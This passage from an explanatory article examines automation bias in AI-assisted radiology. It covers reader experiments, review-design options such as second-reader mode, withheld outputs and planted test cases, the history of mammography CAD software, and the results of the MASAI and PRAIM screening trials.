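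share of cancers the tool misses = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 10 ÷ (10 + 32) = 24%

| Share of cancers the tool misses | Lost, per 1,000 cancers | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 90 | +58 |
| 24% | 77 | 76 | −1 |
| 40% | 128 | 60 | −68 |

With these figures, a tool that misses more than about 24% of cancers makes the readers worse at finding cancer, even though it helps them with most of the cancers they see.

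The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 14% for a reader who already finds 95% of the marked cancers, because that reader can gain at most 5 points. It would rise to 50% if the loss in practice were 10 points instead of 32. The reference standard also matters, because longer follow-up adds cancers that were invisible at the time of the mammogram and so raises the share counted as missed by the tool. But readers would not have found those cancers unaided either, so the tool can't cause readers to miss them, and the average loss per missed cancer falls.

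Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' data allow a rough check. Their tool missed 118 of 379 cancers, or 31%. Two radiologists read each examination without the tool and again with it six weeks later, settling doubtful cases by discussion. With the tool, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, so the total fell from 307 to 284. If all the losses were among the cancers the tool missed and all the gains were among those it flagged, the readers' detection rate fell by 33 percentage points in the first group and rose by 6 in the second. Gains and losses would then balance at a miss rate of 16%, about half the tool's actual rate. The paper doesn't report how the changes divide between the two groups, and two of the three readers were among its authors.

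With the tool, readers missed 23 more cancers but made 71 fewer false recalls among the 379 healthy women (53 instead of 124). Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias, which fit this pattern to different degrees. In the first, the tool pulls readers towards its own balance between misses and false alarms, so one kind of error becomes rarer and the other more common. This can be useful if the tool's threshold suits the programme. In the second, readers copy the tool's errors and make more of both kinds.

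The individual readings look mostly like the first form. After seeing the tool's output, the readers withdrew 168 flags and added only 6. Of the 168 withdrawals, 111 were correct and 57 left a woman with cancer unflagged. The readers mostly withdrew flags for mild suspicions. One reader withdrew 48% of the flags she had put in the lowest suspicious category, 10% of those in the next and none in the highest. A cancer that the tool misses is therefore more likely to lose its flag if it looks subtle to the reader than if it looks obvious.

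In other tasks, assistance can improve overall accuracy even when the tool is much less accurate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the gains and losses would break even if the AI were wrong 74% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the break-even point was 58%. These figures combine healthy and sick patients, and participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

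### How readers can neglect a tool and still follow its errors

These results can be consistent with the experiment with 227 radiologists, which found automation neglect, meaning that on average the radiologists gave the tool's output much too little weight. Even readers who give a tool too little weight on average can give it enough to abandon a correct diagnosis when the tool makes a confident error.

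In that experiment, the weights were 0.26 for the tool and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. Suppose a patient has cancer and the radiologist, reading alone, puts the probability at 60%. The tool misses the cancer and returns a score so low that it should divide the odds by 50. A radiologist with these weights divides them by only about 2.8 and ends up at 34%. If the radiologist recalls patients above 50%, the tool's score has turned a correct decision into a wrong one, even though the radiologist gave the score only about a quarter of the weight it should have had.

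If the two readings were independent, someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have estimated a 3% chance of cancer and missed it too. Nobody can know in advance which confident outputs are wrong. So a count of diagnoses that changed from right to wrong measures the harm done by a tool's errors, but it isn't enough to establish that readers trusted the tool too much. Researchers also need the cases in which the tool was right, so they can work out how much weight readers should have given it to get the best results across all cases.

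*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, and they gave it moderate weight, according to a statistical model of their answers. But in 7% of the readings, wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgement. Under time pressure, the experts moved closer to the AI's estimates. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors appeared larger.

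## Designing the review so that it catches the tool's errors

A hospital can seldom change a tool's neural network, but it usually has some control over how the output reaches the radiologist. The output can appear before or after the first reading, as a word, a score or a mark on the image, and with or without an explanation. The hospital also decides what radiologists learn about the tool beforehand and whether the result stays in the patient's record. Most experiments on these choices are small, and two of the largest tested hospital clinicians who were not radiologists.

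### Reading first, then looking at the output

Radiologists can see the tool's marks from the start, in concurrent reading, or only after reading the images without them, in second-reader mode. Second-reader mode should protect better against missed disease, because the radiologist searches the whole image before an absence of marks could make that search less careful.

Evidence from older detection software supports having the radiologist read the image before seeing the software's output. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which poor software significantly worsened mammogram reading when radiologists consulted it while reading. In another study it cites, radiologists who used software this way read faster than they did without it but found less disease. A radiologist who reads first gives up that time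 saving.

MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, used second-reader mode. Readers in the AI group read each mammogram first without the tool's marks and then with them, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. No group saw the marks from the start, so we can't tell from the trial how much the reading order contributed to the results.

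A weaker safeguard is to let radiologists choose when to see the AI's suggestion. In an experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues hid the suggestion behind a button. Radiologists clicked it in 84% of tasks, mostly in the second half of the time they spent on a case.

In the X-ray study where participants answered before they saw the AI's feedback, they could still change their answers, and wrong feedback lowered their accuracy. A department could therefore let radiologists add flags after seeing the tool's output but not withdraw them. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, this rule would have kept 57 correct flags that readers withdrew, along with 111 false ones. Half the women in that set had cancer, so in screening, where cancer is much rarer, the rule would keep many more false flags for each cancer. If a tool's main benefit is reducing false alarms, the rule would remove most of that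 benefit. As a compromise, a second radiologist could decide whenever the first wants to withdraw a flag.

The rule would save time because the radiologist would need to check the output only where the tool flagged something the first reading did not. In the earlier screening example, the tool flags 568 of 10,000 women, so at least 94% of examinations would need no second look. Second looks would probably change few reports. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an evaluation of software that looks for findings radiologists missed, cites disagreement rates of 1% to 3% between radiologists on everyday X-rays.

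### A word, a box or a score

In the chest X-ray experiment with made-up AI results, Bernstein and colleagues always showed the word "Normal" or "Abnormal". In the last session, they also drew a box around the suspicious region on images labelled abnormal. Radiologists missed the four cancers that the "AI" called normal 33.0% of the time without boxes and 20.7% of the time in the session with boxes (p = 0.04).

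This is surprising, because those four images had no box in either session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved effort, which left readers more attention for images without one. Familiarity is a simpler explanation, because the session with boxes always came last, when the five radiologists were reading the same 90 images for the fourth time. The difference is also only two or three of 20 readings.

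Showing radiologists how certain the tool is may help more than showing them which parts of the image influenced its result. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested both on breast lesions in a category that usually leads to biopsy. A heat map with a certainty figure improved accuracy by 2.8%, but a heat map alone did not. The certainty figure also had the most influence on whether readers changed a diagnosis. The study apparently had only about four readers, since one of the published correlations (r = 0.98, p = 0.02) fits a sample of that size.

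Readers who rely on a score this much need to know what it means. In Taib and colleagues' study, a mark with a score of 10 out of 100 seems to have reassured some of the mammogram readers. A department could use its own verified cases to calculate how often marks with each score turn out to be cancer, and display that share instead. A label such as "Cancer in 3 of 100 such marks" is harder to misread than a score of 10, although none of these experiments compared the two.

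### Withholding uncertain output

Developers can also program a tool to withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. Most evaluations of this are simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no output decides exactly as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who were hospital physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, not radiologists.

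The clinicians read summaries of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are common causes, and a patient can have any combination of them or none. For each disease, the clinicians estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the matching treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids). At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to set the reference standard.

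Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. They used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions for 45 patients, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong. Three of the six patients each clinician judged with AI had at least one of these 28 predictions.

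The main results cover only those 28 predictions:

| | No AI | Mostly wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented nearly all of the increase in unnecessary treatment that wrong scores caused, but none of the increase in missed treatment. Among 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, clinicians would make 71 errors with no AI, 96 when shown the wrong scores and 83 when the scores were withheld. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. The improvement from 50% to 55% correct is less certain, because the published tests compare each AI condition only with no AI.

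The most likely reason for the missed treatment is that clinicians read a missing score as "no disease". Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians in the withholding group to tick a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing. The visible scores may also have drawn attention away from the missing ones. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for another. The researchers suggested both explanations but did not test them. Clinicians also rated patients as slightly harder to diagnose when scores were missing, so the missing scores didn't simply reassure them.

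Experience with decision-support software may help clinicians catch the tool's errors. Missed treatment rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such software before and by 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatment. A real tool also can't use the diagnosis to decide which scores to withhold. It would withhold scores near its threshold but still show wrong scores far from it, so a hospital should expect a smaller benefit than in the experiment.

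A product that checks a CT scan for 26 findings could withhold two and display the other 24, which closely resembles this experiment. A tool that answers a single question can only show its answer or withhold it. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment with this second kind of tool, by Bondi and colleagues (2022), in which withholding did reduce the harm from wrong output on a wildlife conservation task.

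Second-reader mode might solve the problem. If a radiologist records an answer for every finding before learning which outputs are missing, a missing output can't influence that answer. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians looked at each patient's details before seeing the scores, but recorded their decisions only after seeing them.

### Explanations

The usual explanation for an imaging tool's output is a heat map or box highlighting the regions that most influenced it. In principle, a radiologist who sees an irrelevant region highlighted will discount the output.

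That did not happen in an earlier randomised experiment by the same group, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 457 hospital clinicians, again not radiologists, diagnosed the same three diseases. Some of the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

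| Compared with 73.0% accuracy unaided | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The 2.3-point benefit of explaining the biased AI could easily be due to chance. In the 2025 experiment, wrong output again caused harm, reducing correct treatment decisions by 12 points.

The kind of explanation a tool gives can affect how physicians use its advice. In an online experiment in 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with invented AI advice that was wrong for two. Some saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical image of the suggested disease, much as a similar-case search would show. When the advice was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with the box and 85.3% with the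 typical image. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw the box also followed the advice faster, whether or not it was right. Every participant got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found that radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays did better when the AI's output came with an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. The detection rate was 90.4% in both groups, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. If that rate is the sensitivity, specificity was about 77% with explanations and 68% without.

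A heat map gives the radiologist a place to check when the tool raises a false alarm. If the tool misses a tumour, the map usually highlights nothing there, and a highlight elsewhere may draw the radiologist's attention away from the tumour. Even a correct highlight explains only part of a diagnosis. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, found that one type of explanation let readers check which lesions the AI had found but not how it had determined the cancer's stage.

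In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' mammogram experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps also made no significant difference to errors. The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they were available, most often before looking at the AI's suggestion. They seem to have used them to decide where to look rather than to check the AI. They gave more than a glance to a second type of explanation, a chart of features such as the shape and density of a lump, in only 9% of cases.

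*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists using a language model did best when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses, a format radiologists know well. A narrow tool that returns only a score has no such reasoning to show.

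### Warnings, training and error rates

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested whether a warning makes radiologists more critical. Participants rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, and the invented AI suggested the wrong category for 8 of the 30 breasts. Some radiologists first watched a video about the potential of medical AI, some about its pitfalls, and some about both. A control group watched no video.

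Across the experiment, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The videos made no significant difference, but with 92 radiologists split into seven groups of about 13, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. More than half of the radiologists read fewer than 10 mammograms a week, and 71% had never used such software.

Tutorials have had similarly disappointing results. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compared an informative introductory tutorial with a reflective one in a simulation with lung nodules on CT. The choice of tutorial did not significantly change radiologists' assessments. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, 50 practice cases weren't enough to teach participants how to weigh the tool's output.

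A general warning may fail because radiologists still won't know which outputs to doubt. Training could use verified local cases that the tool got wrong, giving the correct answer after each one, so that radiologists learn what its errors look like. Conti and colleagues recommend targeted training, as does Elnaeem (2026) in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for staff who perform ultrasound scans. Neither paper reports a trial of such training.

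Departments can also tell radiologists how often the tool errs. Bernstein and colleagues told all their radiologists that the AI's AUC was above 0.85, so their experiment can't show whether that information helped. An AUC is also of little use for judging a single image. The wording probably matters too. In the earlier screening example, the tool's "normal" results are right 99.9% of the time, and it misses one cancer in ten. The first figure gives a radiologist a reason to search less. Error rates for particular kinds of disease may be the most useful. A radiologist who knows that a tool often misses subacute bleeds in the skull, like the one Flanders described, knows what to look for when it flags nothing.

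### Keeping or deleting the tool's result

Radiologists may agree with a tool partly to avoid a record of having overruled it. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by showing radiologists the same AI results in different sessions. In one session they told the radiologists that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted.

| | Result kept | Result deleted | Difference |
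|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in the eight healthy patients the "AI" called abnormal | 86.0% | 80.5% | Significant (p = 0.03) |
| Misses in the four cancers it called normal | 33.0% | 26.7% | Not significant (p = 0.13) |

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the difference in false alarms is about 2 readings out of 40. No radiologist in the experiment could be sued, so the fear of a lawsuit might have a larger effect in practice.

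Deleting the tool's results has a serious drawback, because the hospital can no longer check whether the tool flagged a cancer that the radiologist missed. Elnaeem wants staff to document when and how AI contributed to an examination. If the law allows it, a hospital could keep the results in an audit log separate from the patient's record. But radiologists who know about the log may behave as if the results were in the record, and Bernstein and colleagues did not test the use of a separate log.

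### Planted test cases

Screening radiologists rarely see a cancer that the tool missed. Airport security staff also rarely see weapons, so some airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A radiology department could likewise insert old examinations into the reading list, each with a verified diagnosis and a wrong output from the tool, and tell the radiologist the answer right after the reading.

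In the screening example, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day encounters a cancer that the tool missed about once in 25 working days. Planting one such case a day would make them about 26 times as frequent and add roughly 2% to the reading. The planted cases would also show how often the radiologist catches the tool's misses. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 planted cases, or nearly five months for one reader. Ten readers together would need two weeks, but this would give only their average rate.

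None of the experiments discussed here tested planting cancer cases among real examinations, and the side effects are hard to predict. Planting one cancer in every 50 examinations would more than triple the share of examinations that show cancer, and readers in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study recalled far more healthy women when cancers were common. Radiologists may also learn to recognise planted cases by an old image style or a missing history. The software must keep these cases out of real patients' records, and the radiologists should know that the department uses them.

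### A procedure a department could adopt

The procedure below is for screening mammograms. "Tested" means that one of the experiments above compared the step with an alternative. The times are based on 79 seconds per mammogram, the average in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment. They also include 19 seconds to consider the tool's output, the average with a box in the experiment with 220 physicians. The 5 seconds for recording an answer is a guess.

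| Step | Evidence | Cost in reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use, practise on 50 verified local cases that include the tool's misses and false alarms | Partly tested: ordinary practice cases were not enough | About 80 minutes, once |
| Learn which kinds of cancer the tool misses most | Untested | A few minutes, once |
| Read the images and record an answer before any output appears | Partly tested, with older software | 5 seconds per examination, and no time saved by concurrent reading |
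| Check the output only where the tool flagged something the reader did not | Untested | 19 seconds for each of these examinations |
| Show the flag as a mark on the image, not only as a word | Tested, with five radiologists | None |
| Ask a second radiologist before withdrawing a recorded flag | Untested | 79 seconds of the second radiologist's time per case |
| If the tool withholds its output, display "not assessed", but only after the reader has recorded an answer | Partly tested: a similar message shown before the decision did not prevent missed disease | A few seconds for each of these examinations |
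| Keep the output and both answers in an audit log, outside the patient's record if the law allows | Partly tested: only keeping against deleting | None |
| Plant one case a day in which the tool is wrong | Untested | About 100 seconds a day |

For a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day, the daily review steps would add about 7 minutes to the 66 minutes spent reading, not counting second opinions and withheld outputs. Recording the first answer accounts for about 4 of those 7 minutes. Checking the tool's output on every examination would take 16 minutes a day instead of 1.

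## Testing assisted reading on patients

A reader study ends when the radiologist records an answer. Nobody recalls a patient, takes a biopsy or waits two years to see whether a cancer appears, so the study can't show whether the tool helps patients. It also can't show how radiologists use the tool after months of routine work. An earlier generation of mammography software found extra cancers in experiments but brought no measurable gain in practice in US hospitals.

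### The first computer-aided detection software

The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. In an early reader study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 past mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With the software's marks, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32% without them, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%.

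The software spread quickly once insurers paid for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using the software for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The cost exceeded $400 million a year.

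The results in practice were disappointing. One analysis covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002. At the seven facilities that installed the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, but radiologists found cancers at almost the same rate (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15). Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers after installation, that rise could easily be due to chance. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, specificity fell less, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change.

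Lehman and colleagues then compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, after the software had had time to mature.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the result, so inexperience doesn't explain it. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. That looks like automation bias, but these radiologists read only 12% of their mammograms without the software, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup.

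The laboratory gains may not have carried over because the software produces so many false marks. On the most optimistic estimate, it would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find that cancer, the radiologist would have to act on the one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a large randomised trial, was more favourable, concluding that one reader with the software could be an alternative to double reading. This is consistent with the American results because the trial tested the software as a replacement for a second radiologist, while most American radiologists read alone and used it as an addition.

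Current tools interrupt radiologists far less often than the older software did. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German tool that showed radiologists about 9 alerts per 1,000 women, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Current tools are also neural networks trained on very large datasets, whereas engineers designed much of the older software's logic by hand. These differences are good reasons to expect better results, but people also had good reasons to expect the older software to help.

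### How the Swedish trial worked

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the Swedish screening trial in which radiologists used the tool in second-reader mode. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading and later excluded 19 from the analysis. The women attended sites in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg, in southwest Sweden (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

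In the AI group, each mammogram went through these steps:

1. The software, Transpara version 1.7, gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The software marked suspicious findings on the images to help the radiologists.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

Sánchez reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44.2%, which seems to refer to the number of readings. If two radiologists read a share *x* of examinations and one reads the rest, the programme needs 1 + *x* readings per woman instead of 2, so a 44.2% reduction would mean that about 12% of the women had two readers. The figure doesn't show whether each reading took more or less time than before.

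The table combines the final results with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's press text.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
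| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

MASAI tested the score, the marks and the reduced number of readers together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Because at least one radiologist read each mammogram, the trial doesn't support the plan Katz described for New York, where no radiologist would read the mammograms that the AI classified as normal. Gommers also says in the press text that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

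### The 20% margin and the 12% reduction

MASAI mainly tested whether screening with fewer readings would miss more cancers. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so the researchers used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether the new method is worse by more than a set margin. AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading.

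The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading narrowly passed, because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20.

Double reading left 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. The margin allowed up to 35 more with assisted reading, and the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 32. Whether 35 more would be acceptable depends on how much a programme needs to reduce the number of readings. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a stricter margin.

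The press text states that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also gives this figure, under a title that refers to fewer missed cancers. The 12% figure correctly describes the difference between 82 and 93, but the trial doesn't establish that AI caused it. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten (p = 0.41). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

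MASAI, with 175 interval cancers, was much too small to reliably confirm a 12% reduction in them. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size, a trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers, which would require more than 1.1 million women at the Swedish rates.

The same caution applies to claims about aggressive cancers. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large or advanced (38 against 48), or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive. By a simple calculation, even for aggressive subtypes, where the gap is widest, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about one trial in nine if the methods were equally good. All three differences favour AI, but they are not separate pieces of evidence, because a cancer can fall into more than one category.

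### Did AI find cancers that mattered?

The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret than it looks. The trial counted interval cancers as misses, and by that measure screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it.

The trial randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so both groups should have had about the same number of women with cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. AI-supported screening found 76 more, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings.

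Some of those 65 cancers probably have undetected counterparts in the control group that the next screening may reveal. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms. A woman with such a cancer can have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without any benefit.

The two explanations shift the estimated advantage of AI in opposite directions. If all 65 were overdiagnosed and are excluded, sensitivity with AI falls to 273 out of 355, or 77%, and about half its reported advantage over double reading disappears. If all 65 have undiscovered counterparts in the control group, double reading found only 262 of 420 cancers, or 62%, and the advantage of AI is larger than reported.

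The European panel is optimistic about the additional cancers because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers *in situ*, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. This is reassuring, but a small invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds would help show whether the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, since the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds if the trial mostly led to earlier diagnoses. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

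The MASAI trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Schurz and colleagues found with other Swedish mammograms that a threshold set on one manufacturer's machines can perform badly on another's. MASAI collected no data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the benefit differed between racial or ethnic groups. A programme with a different population would have to measure this itself.

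The software has changed too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with the newer version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The share of screening-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, so more of them would get two readers under the MASAI rule. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The newer version therefore seems better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, but no better with the ones they miss.

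### The German study and its viewer problem

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, is much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. It covered 12 sites in the German screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. The analysis included 119 radiologists and 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could choose between the usual viewing software and a viewer with AI from the German company Vara. If at least one of them used the AI viewer, the examination counted in the AI group.

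The AI viewer tagged the 57% of examinations that looked clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these images without marks, and if the radiologist called them unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert with the location of the suspicious spot. The radiologist could then change the decision or reject the alert.

Letting radiologists choose their viewer made the two groups hard to compare. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the list of waiting examinations before opening any images. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which had a better zoom function and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues who didn't use the AI viewer. As a result, the control group contained a larger share of suspicious examinations.

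Eisemann and colleagues learned about this from radiologists during data collection and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that it would be read in the AI viewer, given the radiologists involved and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They then weighted each examination by its estimated probability of being in the other group.

For example, if a pair of radiologists reads 90 of 100 tagged examinations in the AI viewer and 10 in the usual one, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 gets 0.9. Each group then counts as 9 examinations. If the pair had read 50 in each viewer, each group would count as 25. The method balances the groups and gives the most weight to radiologists who often used both viewers.

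The adjustment changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

After adjustment, the increase in cancers found was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). PRAIM also used a non-inferiority design, with a stricter margin of 10%, and AI-supported reading met it for both cancer detection and recalls.

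The evidence that AI found more cancers is stronger than the evidence that it did so without more recalls. AI found more cancers both before and after adjustment, but the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference in recalls. The adjustment also can't correct for other reasons radiologists may have had to switch viewers. If they moved examinations to the usual software because the images themselves looked suspicious, the control group would gain both cancers and recalls. AI would then look worse at finding cancer and better at avoiding recalls than it is. Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on a placebo comparison, where the effect should have been zero, and got 0.8%. That's a good sign, although the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%.

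The counts for the safety net don't depend on the adjustment:

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them independently. Still, the 204 make up 12% of cancers in the AI group, which fits the overall increase well. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they were shown, and the study doesn't yet show what happened to those women. If many of them had cancer, radiologists were dismissing correct alerts. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had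 tagged as normal.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Detection of ductal carcinoma *in situ* (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and made up about 60% of the additional cancers. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The older American software had also raised DCIS detection without finding more invasive cancers. PRAIM had no interval cancer results when Eisemann and colleagues published it in January 2025, so it can't show how many of the additional diagnoses prevented a later cancer.

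Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those with a safety net alert. These times don't show how much work the AI saved, because the researchers couldn't measure reading time in the control group and normal mammograms are quick to read anyway. Vara staff co-wrote the study.

### Other ways to use AI in screening

Two further studies tested different arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. Two radiologists and the AI read every woman's mammograms, so the researchers could compare the combinations in the same women. AI-STREAM, a Korean study, gave AI support to radiologists who read alone. The table's figures for both studies come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

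| Study | Usual reading | Reading with AI | Change in cancers found (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Two radiologists | One or two, depending on the score | +29% (9% to 51%) |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Two, at least one with the AI viewer | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
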